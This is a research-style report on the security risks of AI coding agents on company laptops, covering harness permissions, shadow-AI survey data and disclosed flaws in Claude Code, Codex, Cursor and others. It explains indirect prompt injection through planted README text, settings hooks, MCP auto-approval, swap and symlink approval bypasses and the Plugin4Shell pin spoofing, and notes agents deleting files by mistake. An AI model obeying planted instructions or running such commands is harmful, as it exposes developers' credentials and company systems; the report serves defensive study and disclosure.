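# Security risks of AI coding agents and vibe coding on company computers

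## How coding agents work on a company computer

A coding agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as editing files or running commands, and tools carry them out. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Cursor, and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot. Developers run them on their work laptops, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes the same tools spreading to analysts, marketers and managers. Earlier AI coding tools suggested a line or a function, which the programmer accepted or rejected. Most of the security questions about agents arise because they run programs on the computer itself, normally under the account of the employee who started them, so the operating system treats their commands as the employee's own.

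Security staff call a laptop or workstation an endpoint, as opposed to a server or the network. Canale and Soulis count as an agent any software that connects to a language model, turns the model's output into actions in a loop, and has its own tools. By that definition, an agent on an endpoint can be a home-made script of a few dozen lines as well as a product someone bought.

### One task, step by step

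Suppose a developer copies a project from GitHub, the code-hosting site, opens its folder in a terminal and asks a coding agent to "install this project and run its tests". The request goes first to the harness, the program that supplies the model's context, runs its tools and enforces its permissions. Claude Code and the Codex command-line program are harnesses. The models they use normally run on the provider's servers.

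The harness builds a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what OpenAI's harness includes: definitions of the available tools, instructions for the particular model, a description of the current file and network limits, standing instructions from several sources, the current folder, and finally the developer's request. Each message has a role that marks how much weight it should have. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The standing instructions have the "user" role, as does the developer's request.

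The model uses this to produce either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. Here the first call would probably open the README, the file where a project's developers explain how to install it. For a JavaScript project, the next call would run `npm install`, which downloads the packages the project depends on.

The harness checks permissions before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. If a company denies every command of Amazon's cloud tool, a developer's narrower allow rule cannot make an exception. The harness enforces these rules, not the model, so instructions in a prompt cannot loosen them. When no rule covers a command such as `npm test` and Claude Code is in manual mode,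 the developer is prompted to approve the command once, approve it from then on in that project, or refuse it. Many prompts also offer a switch to auto mode, in which, according to Anthropic, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Auto mode is now the default for sessions in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code.

The check works only on the text of a command, though. Canale and Soulis point out that `npm install` also runs the install scripts inside the packages it downloads. Neither the rule nor the question on the screen shows what those scripts do.

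The command then runs with the developer's permissions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can use any command the developer could, including build tools, package managers, system utilities and scripts. Codex is more restricted by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system lets its commands write only in the project folder and temporary directories and blocks network access, so Codex would have to ask for approval before an install that needs the network.

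Finally, the harness appends the command's output to the prompt and sends it all back to the model. If a test failed, the prompt now includes the error message, and the model begins a round of searching, editing and rerunning. Bolin says an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the conversation outgrows the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, the harness replaces it with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost at that point. A developer's instruction to leave the customer database alone could be lost this way.

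### What a developer's account can reach

A developer's account usually has access to the company's source code, both on disk and in repositories on a hosting service. It can also read the SSH keys used to log in to other machines, and the tokens that programs keep in configuration files or in environment variables, which are settings that every command inherits. The browser stores session cookies, which websites accept as proof that the user has already signed in. Command-line tools for cloud services also keep logins on disk. Many developers can also start the release system, the automated pipeline that tests, builds and publishes the company's software.

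Ambient authority is power that a program has simply because of where it runs. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) focuses on this kind of authority in agents on cloud machines. In one example, an agent has Amazon credentials because its container does, and uses them while processing a repository from an untrusted source. An agent on the laptop of someone who is signed in to a dozen services may have even more ambient authority. Goel treats release pipelines separately because they often run with production credentials and deployment rights that the agent itself lacks. An agent that can only write a script and trigger a workflow may therefore change live systems indirectly. Goel assumes throughout that the infrastructure works as its designers intended, so none of these risks depends on a software flaw.

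Agents also add to the sensitive data stored on the computer. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain-text file in the user's home folder, so a key that appears once in a command's output is also stored in that file.

An agent in the provider's cloud starts with far less access than one on a laptop. OpenAI runs the cloud version of Codex in isolated containers that cannot access the employee's computer. A setup phase may use the network and any secrets the customer has configured. The system then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the customer turns on internet access. The agent cannot reach the laptop's browser sessions or stray keys, but it still has the source code it needs to do the work, and whatever it writes can still enter the release pipeline. Such agents also leave no trace on the laptop, as Canale and Soulis note, so the company has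 to look for them elsewhere.

### Rule files, skills, MCP servers, plugins and extensions

Most developers customize their agent. The simplest way is to add a rule file, a text file in a project or user folder whose instructions the agent reads when it starts work. Claude Code looks for a file named CLAUDE.md, and other agents use AGENTS.md. According to Anthropic, Claude Code includes this text in every request to the model during a session, and it loads rule files in subfolders when it opens files there. A project copied from the internet can contain its own rule files.

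A skill is a packaged set of instructions for one kind of task, such as deploying a website in the company's preferred way. The documentation for the Agent Skills format defines a skill as a folder with a file named SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts and other resources. Anthropic introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and made it an open standard that December. Claude Code loads only a skill's short description at the start, then loads the full instructions when the agent uses the skill.

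An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Many of these servers run on the laptop, where the agent's application starts them. The official Model Context Protocol guide shows how to install one that manages files, and warns that it runs with the user's account permissions and can perform any file operation the user could perform by hand. A setting in the guide's sample configuration automatically confirms the installation of the server's package. Bolin states that Codex's limits on file and network access apply only to its own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers must provide their own safeguards.

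A Claude Code plugin can bundle skills, MCP servers and hooks, which are scripts or other actions that the harness starts at set moments, such as after every edit. Online marketplaces distribute plugins much as app stores distribute apps. Several coding agents come as editor extensions, an older kind of add-on for programs such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. According to Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security*, the process that runs extensions has the same permissions as the editor.

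For security, it is useful to distinguish which of these components are text and which are programs. A rule file is text, and by design it has no effect until a model reads it and produces a command, which a permission rule may still block. An MCP server or an editor extension is a program that runs code as soon as it starts, whatever the model does. Skills and plugins can contain both text and programs, so a scanner that looks only for malicious code, or only for suspicious instructions, will miss some of their contents.

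### Why text that an agent reads can steer it

A language model receives one sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments into which software splits text. This sequence includes the developer's request, the rule file, the README and the output of the last command. Role labels mark off some of the text, and the model is trained to weigh it accordingly, but the labels do not prevent a sentence in a README from having the effect of an instruction.

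A programmer can send a database the query and the user's data separately, so that the database never executes the data as a command. Language models offer no such separation, so Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call the problem architectural in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*. They expect text filters to remain a fragile defence until someone finds a way to keep trusted instructions and untrusted material apart.

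Programming work increases the risk because the agent often has good reason to follow instructions it reads, such as the README's steps for installing the project. "Run this script before the tests" may be honest documentation or an attack, and the wording can be identical. Liu and colleagues note that the planted text need not contain malware and can be quite neutral in tone, for example a request to perform some task first "for debugging purposes".

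This is called indirect prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads, such as a file or an issue (an entry in a project's public list of bugs and requests), and the instructions lead the agent to do something its user did not ask for. It is indirect because the attacker never types anything into the agent. A successful injection makes a chatbot produce bad text, which the user can ignore, but it can make a coding agent run a command under the developer's account. The agent's design makes these attacks possible, but models sometimes refuse suspicious commands, so experiments are needed to measure how often the attacks succeed.

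Goel describes how such an attack could steal credentials. An attacker writes a README that recommends some shell commands as part of analysing the code. When the agent runs the commands, they inherit the credentials in the environment, and an outgoing request sends those credentials to the attacker's server.

In June 2025, the programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak secrets to a stranger, and removing any one of them prevents that kind of theft. The agent working on the developer's freshly copied project has all three as soon as it may use the network, because the developer's account gives it access to private data and the project contains untrusted content. Codex's default of no network access for commands blocks one way to send data out. The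 trifecta only covers data theft, however, and an agent can delete files on a stranger's instruction without being able to send anything out.

### Vibe coding and reviewed code

OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for a way of programming in which one can "forget that the code even exists". He described working on throwaway weekend projects by accepting every change without reading the diffs (the lists of altered lines), pasting error messages back to the model without comment, and ending up with code he did not understand. The term is now used more broadly, and in this report it means building software by describing it to a model and accepting the code with little or no review.

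Reviewed AI-assisted coding can use the same agent and model as vibe coding, but a person reads the changes, understands them well enough to take responsibility for them, and rejects what is wrong before the software is finished. A lot of coding falls between the two, such as when someone only skims a two-thousand-line diff.

Reviewing code is also different from supervising commands. An engineer may read every changed line before release but let the agent run any command on the laptop, so an install script can finish before the engineer opens the diff. Someone who approves each command by hand may still publish code that nobody has read. Surveys and incident reports about "vibe coding" do not always distinguish between these habits, which expose a company to different kinds of harm.

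### What endpoint security software records

Many companies already run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on each laptop, which records activity and blocks or reports what looks like an attack. It typically logs each program that starts, the command line that started it and the program that launched it, along with changes to files and settings and connections to other machines. It sends these records to a central system where analysts can search them.

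EDR can reconstruct a process tree from the launch records. For the example task, the tree would show the terminal starting the agent, the agent starting a shell (the program that executes typed commands), the shell starting npm, and npm starting an install script. The tree would not include the sentence in the README that led to a command, so an investigator would look for it in the agent's own transcript.

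A behavioural rule is a condition on such events. It can detect new malware, which older antivirus software missed because it compared files with a list of known malware. Canale and Soulis give the classic example of a document editor that starts a shell. People have little reason to launch commands from a document editor, so the event is worth an alert even if no one has seen the malicious document before.

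The same method is harder to apply to agents, because a rule can only use differences that appear in the records, and much of what an agent does on a developer's machine looks like ordinary development work. Canale and Soulis describe a plausible rule that flags any script interpreter that holds an encrypted web connection and has started a shell, directly or through another process. This rule would catch agents, but it would also flag `npm install` when a developer types it by hand, along with many build tools and administrators' scripts.

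### Four risks with different causes

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its rankings of software risks, publishes the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications. A broader grouping by cause is more useful for weighing evidence about coding agents on company computers, and it gives four ways the example task can go wrong.

An outsider can steer the agent by planting an instruction in a file it reads, such as a README. If the model treats the instruction as part of its task, the agent may copy the developer's keys to the outsider's server. Every program involved may be legitimate, because the attack consists of text.

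An agent may install an outsider's malicious software on the device. If one of the packages that `npm install` downloads is malicious, its install script can steal the same keys. The attack works without a planted instruction to mislead the model, and would work the same way if the developer typed the command. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they install. Agents increase the risk because they install packages quickly and often, sometimes without anyone checking the package's name.

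The agent may also do harm without an attacker. If an installation fails, for example, the model may produce a command to clear out the old files that also deletes a folder containing someone's unsaved work. Goel treats agents as "benign but fallible" and attributes part of the danger to agents being able to do more than their task requires. For example, a code-review tool with full shell access can alter files far outside the review.

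Lastly, the agent may write insecure code. For example, a developer might publish code that passes its tests but lacks an access check, which lets any visitor read the customers' records. The damage appears later, in the product rather than on the laptop, and falls largely on other people.

Each cause requires different evidence and a different defence. Blocking network access can keep stolen keys from leaving the laptop, but it doesn't fix a missing access check. A scan of the finished code may find the missing check, but it won't reveal a deleted folder. A survey question about whether a company has had "an AI agent incident" may combine all four causes in one percentage.

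Real attacks can also combine malicious text and malicious software, as when a planted instruction tells the agent to install a malicious package. Liu and colleagues found that removing an assistant's direct access to the terminal did not fully stop their attacks. Planted instructions could still lead the assistant to write harmful system calls into the project's source code, which would execute when a developer ran the program during normal work.

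## How many agents run without approval, from surveys and device inventories

Nobody knows how many coding agents run on company computers without approval. Canale and Soulis propose estimating the number by running a detector silently on a pilot group's laptops for a few weeks. For now, the evidence on shadow AI (AI tools employees use for work without the organisation's approval) comes from surveys and software that lists the tools on developers' machines.

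### How many developers use agents

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked developers about AI tools since 2023. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of developers used such tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Agents spread later, and in April 2026 the company ran a smaller survey that asked, "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?" *Agents on a leash* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that 59% of respondents said yes, up from 31% in the 2025 annual survey, and that daily use rose from 14% to 37%. Some of the increase may come from a change in who answered, since the April survey covered only 1,100 developers and technology professionals (Salivio, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, 2026). Of those respondents, 82% worried about the accuracy and security of agents.

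Stack Overflow's much larger annual survey, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), received 30,903 responses from 169 countries. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, the survey asked people whether they used AI tools or agents in their jobs and let them select which kinds. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66% of AI users used coding agents. Claude Code (66%) and GitHub Copilot (59%) were the most common agents, and 73% of people who used coding assistants or agents did so daily.

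These figures are less reliable than the headline sample size suggests. Only about 14,400 people, fewer than half of all respondents, answered the questions on attitudes to AI and trust in it. Participation was also voluntary, and developers with strong views on AI may have been more willing to take part.

JetBrains (2026), which makes programming tools and has its own coding agent, found higher use in a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July 2026. In that survey, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. JetBrains describes the sample as globally representative, and its figures include agents that run in the cloud as well as those on the developer's own computer.

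All these percentages combine approved and unapproved use. A developer whose employer pays for Claude Code counts the same as one who installed it without telling anyone.

### Policy violations and concealment

The best-known figures on unapproved use come from a 2025 global study by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, with the accounting firm KPMG. Canale and Soulis report that the study had 48,000 respondents and that 58% of employees regularly used AI tools for work. Some 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

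Neither number measures shadow AI, because an employee can break a policy while using an approved tool, for example by giving it customer data that the policy excludes. Employees can also use a tool the IT department has never heard of without breaking an AI policy, if their company doesn't have one. This second case may be common, since only 37% of the organisations in IBM's 2025 study of data breaches had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI.

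People may also hide AI use for reasons unrelated to approval. In a 2024 study of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, which Canale and Soulis also cite, 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. They might worry about looking replaceable even if their company allows AI. The same study found that 78% of AI users brought their own AI tools to work, which is a closer measure of unapproved use. But both studies cover AI in general, including browser chatbots, which cannot run commands on a laptop as coding agents can.

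Surveys of security managers mostly measure how worried they are. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 92% were concerned about the security implications of AI agents across their workforce. In Snyk's *The End of Human Speed Security*, half of security leaders said that AI was already acting in their organisation without direct human review, although Snyk concedes that some of this is "perceived". Both companies sell security products. Managers are also poorly placed to estimate unapproved use because they may not know about tools that employees never reported. Canale and Soulis cite a review of 107 studies of unapproved technology, which concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much of it their companies have. Most of those studies predate coding agents.

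### What scans of developers' machines have found

A device inventory avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on anyone's answers. Snyk's *Agent Scan*, for example, searches a computer for agents, skills and MCP servers. It can run once from the command line or regularly in the background. Agents usually list their MCP servers in settings files, so a scanner can find a server that isn't running.

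The most cited inventory, Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026), found MCP servers on the machines of 50.8% of developers. Some 43% used at least two AI coding environments, including 37% who used at least three. One in twelve developers with MCP servers had a setup with a problem that Snyk rated high or critical.

Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* (2026) describes the data as "anonymized telemetry" that Snyk collected and analysed. In its public summaries, Snyk does not name the customers, state whether all the developers worked for customers, or explain how machines came to be in the sample. If many of the machines belonged to people who had installed a scanner for AI tools, the share with an MCP server would probably be higher than among developers generally. Snyk published the figures on the day it announced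 a product for controlling agents and their add-ons. In that announcement, Snyk (2026) put the count at nearly 9,700 environments.

The figures on skills come from a different group, the companies that were Snyk's early "design partners" for the product. At those companies, 22.8% of developers had at least one skill, and those developers had an average of 18.

Snyk did not compare the servers with lists of what each employer had approved, so the 50.8% includes servers that a company installed deliberately. Snyk wrote that MCP servers "may be installed on developer machines outside the centralized inventory", but gave no count of such servers. Canale and Soulis report this possibility as something Snyk found.

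Approval would likely be difficult to manage. Snyk found 4,524 unique server configurations among about 4,900 developers (50.8% of 9,700). Some configurations may differ only in a minor setting, but a short list of permitted servers would probably not cover what these developers had installed.

In August 2026, Snyk (2026) announced that most security programmes see only about a third of their organisation's AI. The data came from the code repositories of more than 3,000 customer accounts, not from laptops. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) reports that the AI footprint was about three times larger once Snyk counted the components around the models, such as agent frameworks and MCP servers. The "third" therefore appears to be the share a team would see if it listed only its models. Snyk also found agentic architectures in 33% of the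 accounts, but that figure is unrelated.

### Why the figures disagree

JetBrains's 90%, Stack Overflow's 59% and Snyk's 50.8% can all be correct because they measure different things. JetBrains's figure includes a developer who runs Claude Code every day without an MCP server, but Snyk's does not. Someone who tried an MCP server in the spring and forgot about it could be counted only by Snyk. Agents in a provider's cloud count in the JetBrains survey but not in a scan of laptops. Researchers who look for traces of agents in published code count projects instead. Robbes and colleagues, whom Canale and Soulis cite, estimated that 22.2% to 28.7% of 128,018 GitHub projects used coding agents.

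The meaning of "agent" also varies. In January 2026, JetBrains (2026) found that 90% of developers regularly used at least one AI tool at work, a category that includes simple code completion. By the summer, the company reported that 90% used coding agents weekly. Agents spread quickly in those months, but products such as GitHub Copilot offer both completion and an agent mode, and respondents may not distinguish between them the way researchers do.

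The samples also come from different populations. Stack Overflow's April survey included students and academic researchers, who used agents less often than software architects did. MCP surveys have the same problem. Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026* (2026) reports that nearly half of software companies use MCP in production. That is close to Snyk's 50.8%, but Stacklok's respondents described company projects rather than individual laptops. Stacklok, itself a vendor, surveyed 100 senior technical leaders in each of three industries, mostly at large American companies. Even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

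Surveys also have an error that is hard to correct, because an employee who hides a tool from the IT department may leave it out of a survey too, especially one run by the employer. A scan would find that tool on a company laptop but not on the employee's own computer. To count unapproved agents, a company would have to scan all its machines and compare the results with its list of approved tools.

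### A model of tools that create more tools

Canale and Soulis argue that agents could make unapproved technology grow faster than earlier waves did. An employee who adopts an unapproved application adds one item to the company's stock of unknown software. An employee who adopts an unapproved agent may also add the scripts, scheduled tasks and MCP servers that the agent creates. Some of these can call a language model and create further tools without a person's involvement. The paper calls all of these products "artifacts" and describes their growth from one month to the next with a formula:

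Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ) Xₜ + ρAₜ

- Xₜ is the number of unapproved artifacts in month t.
- Aₜ is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent that month.
- ρ (rho) is the number of artifacts each of those employees creates per month with the agent.
- δ (delta) is the share of artifacts that disappear each month, because the company removes them or people abandon them.
- φ (phi) is the share of artifacts that are themselves agentic.
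- σ (sigma) is the number of new artifacts that each agentic artifact creates per month.

If σφ is smaller than δ, the stock of artifacts levels off at ρN/(δ − σφ) once all N employees use unapproved agents. If σφ is larger, artifacts reproduce faster than they disappear and the stock grows exponentially.

Suppose all 100 employees of a hypothetical company use unapproved agents and each creates one artifact every two months (ρ = 0.5), so together they add 50 artifacts a month. One artifact in five is agentic (φ = 0.2), and each agentic artifact creates a new artifact every two months (σ = 0.5), so existing artifacts create an average of 0.10 new artifacts each per month (σφ = 0.10). The company starts with no artifacts. The two columns differ only in how many artifacts disappear each month.

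| Time elapsed | 15% disappear each month (below the threshold) | 5% disappear each month (above the threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50 | 50 |
| 12 months | 460 | 796 |
| 24 months | 708 | 2,225 |
| 60 months | 954 | 17,679 |

In the first case, the total approaches 1,000, or ten artifacts per employee. Canale and Soulis get the same limit from their own illustrative values, and it is ten times the level they show for unapproved tools without agents. Removing artifacts faster therefore stops the exponential growth but does not bring the total back down to that level. Near the threshold, a small change in the removal rate also changes the limit greatly. If 11% of artifacts disappeared each month instead of 15%, the limit would be 5,000.

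The paper states that the model's parameter values were chosen to show the different patterns of growth, not measured. It does not claim that any company is above the threshold, and it reports no known measurement of σ, on which the exponential case depends. The closest evidence it cites is Merlin Stein's study of 177,436 agent tools, in which tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. This shows agents taking more actions, but it doesn't show their scripts producing more scripts.

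The formula also leaves out limits such as computing budgets and the number of useful tasks. Even an accurate count of artifacts would be a poor measure of risk, because it gives a forgotten script that renames photos the same weight as an MCP server with access to the customer database.

### Whether bans reduce unapproved use

Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023, after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Discussions of shadow AI often cite the case. It shows why a company might impose a ban, but accounts of the ban do not establish whether Samsung's employees then stopped using such tools.

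The most direct support for the view that bans fail comes from another model. Bello and Hastings (2026), whom Canale and Soulis cite, modelled how companies govern AI tools that employees bring to work. In their model, banning the tools left almost as much risk as the baseline policy. The result depends on their assumptions about how employees respond, and they did not observe employees under a ban.

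Canale and Soulis argue that a company that blocks tools it cannot see will push employees towards personal devices and websites. This is plausible, but they do not test it. In the 2025 global study, 44% admitted breaking their organisation's AI policy, so rules do not eliminate such use, though the share might have been higher without them.

The usual alternative to a ban is to offer approved tools, but results from the same study suggest this may only partly work. Of the employees who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. These figures add up to 112%, so at least 12% used both, although some employers may have permitted the public tools.

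A proper test of a ban would compare employees' use before and after it, ideally with a similar group that had no ban, and would have to include personal devices. If Canale and Soulis are right that use moves to those devices, a company that checked only its own laptops would count the ban as a success even though employees were still using the tools at home.

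## Flaws that researchers have disclosed in coding tools

Most evidence on whether an outsider could take over a coding agent comes from security researchers who look for flaws, report them privately to the maker, and publish once the maker has fixed them or declined to. Many of these flaws get a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue that security teams use to check whether their software needs an update. Many of the researchers work for companies that sell security products, but a flaw report is easier to check than a survey figure because it describes how a particular version behaves, and makers often confirm the flaw by changing the code.

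The security company Check Point presented six CVE-numbered flaws at the RSA Conference in March 2026. According to daily.dev's *How AI Coding Tools Crushed the Endpoint Security Fortress*, they affected Claude Code, Codex CLI, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI (a CLI is a program used from the terminal). Check Point also argued in the talk that EDR cannot see these tools, but the flaws do not establish that. Exposure Brief, a security news digest, describes all six as architectural problems, not implementation bugs. Check Point's own reports suggest a mixture, since small patches removed several of the flaws while others follow from a design that the tools' makers defend.

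### Project settings that run code

A project's settings can start programs, for example to format the code after each edit. Teams like this because everyone who copies the project gets the same setup, but it also lets anyone who can change the project's files choose commands that run on colleagues' laptops.

The usual safeguard is workspace trust, which Microsoft added to Visual Studio Code in 2021. When someone opens an unfamiliar folder, the editor asks whether they trust it. Until they agree, the editor stays in a restricted mode that shows the files but disables features that could run the project's code. Claude Code and other terminal agents ask a similar question at startup. One answer replaces many small decisions, but the user has to give it when they know least about the folder.

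In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) tested what Claude Code did after a user accepted its trust dialog. They built a project whose settings contained a hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. Researchers often use the calculator as a harmless stand-in for malware. Because the dialog's text said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", they expected a second prompt before the hook ran, but the calculator opened as soon as they accepted. They then used the same method to gain remote control of the test machine.

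Once a user agreed to open a folder, Claude Code would run any hook in it without asking again. Anyone with permission to commit changes can edit the settings file, and outsiders can slip an edit into a proposed change. Donenfeld and Vanunu add that reviewers tend to see such files as metadata and check them less carefully than code. Check Point reported the flaw in July 2025, and Anthropic finished its fix in late August. The fix made the warning more explicit when someone opens a project with untrusted settings, but it did not add a separate approval for each hook.

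Daily AI Bites reports that the security company Adversa tried a one-keypress attack of this kind on four major agents and that all four behaved alike. An Adversa spokesperson called the behaviour "a convention shared across agentic coding CLIs". Commands can also come from another program's settings. Pixee's *It Escaped Three Times* (2026) summarises research by Manifold Security, which found eight flaws in seven command-line agents. Each flaw let a project's settings for Git, the version-control program that coding agents use constantly, run commands with the developer's permissions. An agent that checked only its own settings file would miss these commands. Four of the eight were still unpatched on 1 September 2026.

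### MCP servers that start without proper consent

After Anthropic improved its warning, Donenfeld and Vanunu looked for a way to avoid the dialog altogether and found one in how Claude Code handled MCP servers. A project can list the servers it needs, and Claude Code had a setting that approved all of them at once, to spare teams repeated questions. The project's own settings file could turn this on, so a project could approve its own servers. In the test, the calculator opened on top of the trust dialog before anyone could have read it. Anthropic's fix, in September 2025, stops MCP servers from starting before the user approves, whatever the project's settings.

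Codex CLI had a similar flaw. It normally reads its configuration from the user's home folder, which a stranger's project cannot change. Mill and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-61260*, found that a file in a project could redirect Codex to a configuration inside the project. Codex trusted this configuration because of its location, even though a project file had set that location, and started the MCP servers listed there without asking the user. In August 2025, 13 days after Check Point's report, OpenAI issued a fix that stops projects from silently redirecting Codex this way.

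A third Claude Code flaw could expose a user's API key, the credential that identifies a paying customer, without a malicious program on the laptop. One setting determines which server receives Claude Code's requests to the model, and a project could change it to an attacker's address. Claude Code sent its first requests, each containing the key, before the user had answered the trust dialog. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key could give access to a whole team's files in a shared workspace on Anthropic's service. The service blocked downloads of uploaded files, but the researchers got around this by having Claude make a copy. Since December 2025, Claude Code has sent no requests until the user accepts the dialog.

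ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* lists the severity of this last flaw as 5.3 out of 10, against 8.7 for each of the other two. The flaw leaks information rather than giving an attacker control of a machine, but for a company with many files in a shared workspace, the leak could do more damage than one compromised laptop.

### Agents that rewrite settings themselves

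In all these cases, the attacker had to put a settings file into the project. An attacker may be able to get a coding agent to write that file instead.

The security researcher Ari Marzouk spent about six months looking for attacks on AI code editors and named the results IDEsaster. The Hacker News (2025) reports more than 30 flaws, 24 of them with CVE numbers, in products including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. The attacks combine indirect prompt injection with the editors' intended features. Planted text first misleads the agent. The agent then uses a tool that needs no approval, such as one that edits project files, and an ordinary editor feature acts on the edited file.

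A settings file may name a helper program that the editor runs to check code. If a coding agent changes that name, the editor may run an attacker's program. Some editors also fetch a web address that appears in a file to learn what format the file should have. If the agent has written private data into the address, the fetch sends that data to the attacker's server. These features posed little danger when only the developer edited the files, but the editors' makers kept assuming this was the case after they added an agent that could edit them too.

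Marzouk told The Hacker News that the most surprising finding was that some attack chains worked on every AI editor in the study. These chains still depend on the model following the planted text.

One remedy is to require approval before an agent edits a sensitive file, but gaps can easily remain, as two flaws in Cursor show. AI Productivity describes a flaw in which malicious content led Cursor's agent to rewrite its MCP settings and so run commands with the developer's privileges. In the other, Cursor protected certain files, but a mistake in how it handled capital letters in file paths let an attacker bypass the protection. Cursor fixed this in version 1.7. A list of protected files also has to grow whenever an editor gains a feature that acts on a new kind of file.

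### Approved items that change afterwards

In Check Point's "swap attack" on Cursor, also known as MCPoison, an attacker changes a command after a user has approved it. The attacker, who needs access to a shared project, adds an MCP server with a harmless command. After a colleague reviews and approves it, the attacker replaces the command. Cursor had tied the approval to the server's name, so it ran the new command without asking again whenever the colleague opened the project. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3, in July 2025, by asking for approval whenever an MCP server entry changes.

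Mill and Vanunu found the same weakness in Codex, which did not check again when a server's command changed. An entry could therefore be harmless when a reviewer accepted it into the project and malicious a week later. Companies that rely on code review may miss the second edit because it can look like a routine change to a server everyone already uses.

An agent can also change something other than what the user approved, even if nothing is edited after the approval. In July 2026, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw called GhostApproval. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a symlink flaw that bypasses approval. A symlink is a file that redirects to another file, possibly in a different folder. A malicious project can use one to make the agent reach outside the project folder. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw high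 or critical and fixed it, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers*.

An approval tied to an item's exact contents would lapse as soon as those contents changed. Plugin marketplaces already had a version of this, called pinning.

### Pinned plugins whose contents the agent never checks

A plugin marketplace is a catalogue that lists where the agent can download each plugin, often a Git repository that the plugin's author controls. The author could replace the code after it passes review. To prevent this, the catalogue can pin the plugin to a commit, a saved snapshot of the code with a 40-character identifier called a hash. The agent should then install only that snapshot.

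AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, showed that four major agents requested a pinned snapshot from Git but never checked that they had received it. A Git branch, which is a named line of development, can have a name that looks exactly like a snapshot's hash. If a name matches both, Git may use the branch. Whoever controls the repository can therefore make the agent install different code while the pin appears intact. Gemini CLI looked up the code slightly differently but had an equivalent weakness.

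The attacker gains whatever access the plugin has, which is normally the same as the employee's. AIR calls this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to do anything beyond having the plugin installed. The attacker does need control of the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways this can happen: the plugin's author turns malicious, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the repository gets a new owner.

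Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, says the flaw can be fixed with one line of code that compares the downloaded snapshot with the pin and stops if they differ. AIR notified all four makers in June 2026. Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the makers' own pages on 27 September and found that the makers' responses varied.

| Agent | Fix | What the maker had published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released in June | Release notes that do not mention the flaw |
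| Codex | Version 0.146.0, which AIR verified in August | A changelog entry about verifying pinned plugins |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Documentation that describes pinned installs as immune to branch changes |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | A move of consumer users to another product, Antigravity CLI |

AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says that customers who used them were not affected. Donenfeld and Vanunu had described their Claude Code flaws as a supply-chain risk seven months before AIR called Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. GitHub rejects branch names that look like hashes, as AIR acknowledges, so for three of the four agents the attack needs a plugin hosted somewhere else. AIR's headline refers to "millions of agents affected", but the company gives no count of developers with such a plugin. AIR is right that a marketplace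 cannot fully solve the problem, because the missing check belongs in the agent.

### Where makers think their responsibility ends

Toolmakers do not accept every report as a flaw. Kwon's personal blog post *It's not a bug, it's spec* discusses an attack that uses planted text to rewrite an editor's MCP settings and so run code. According to Kwon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft declined to issue CVE numbers for their own tools because rewriting the file "requires explicit user permission". Kwon objects that users often give this permission just by installing the editor.

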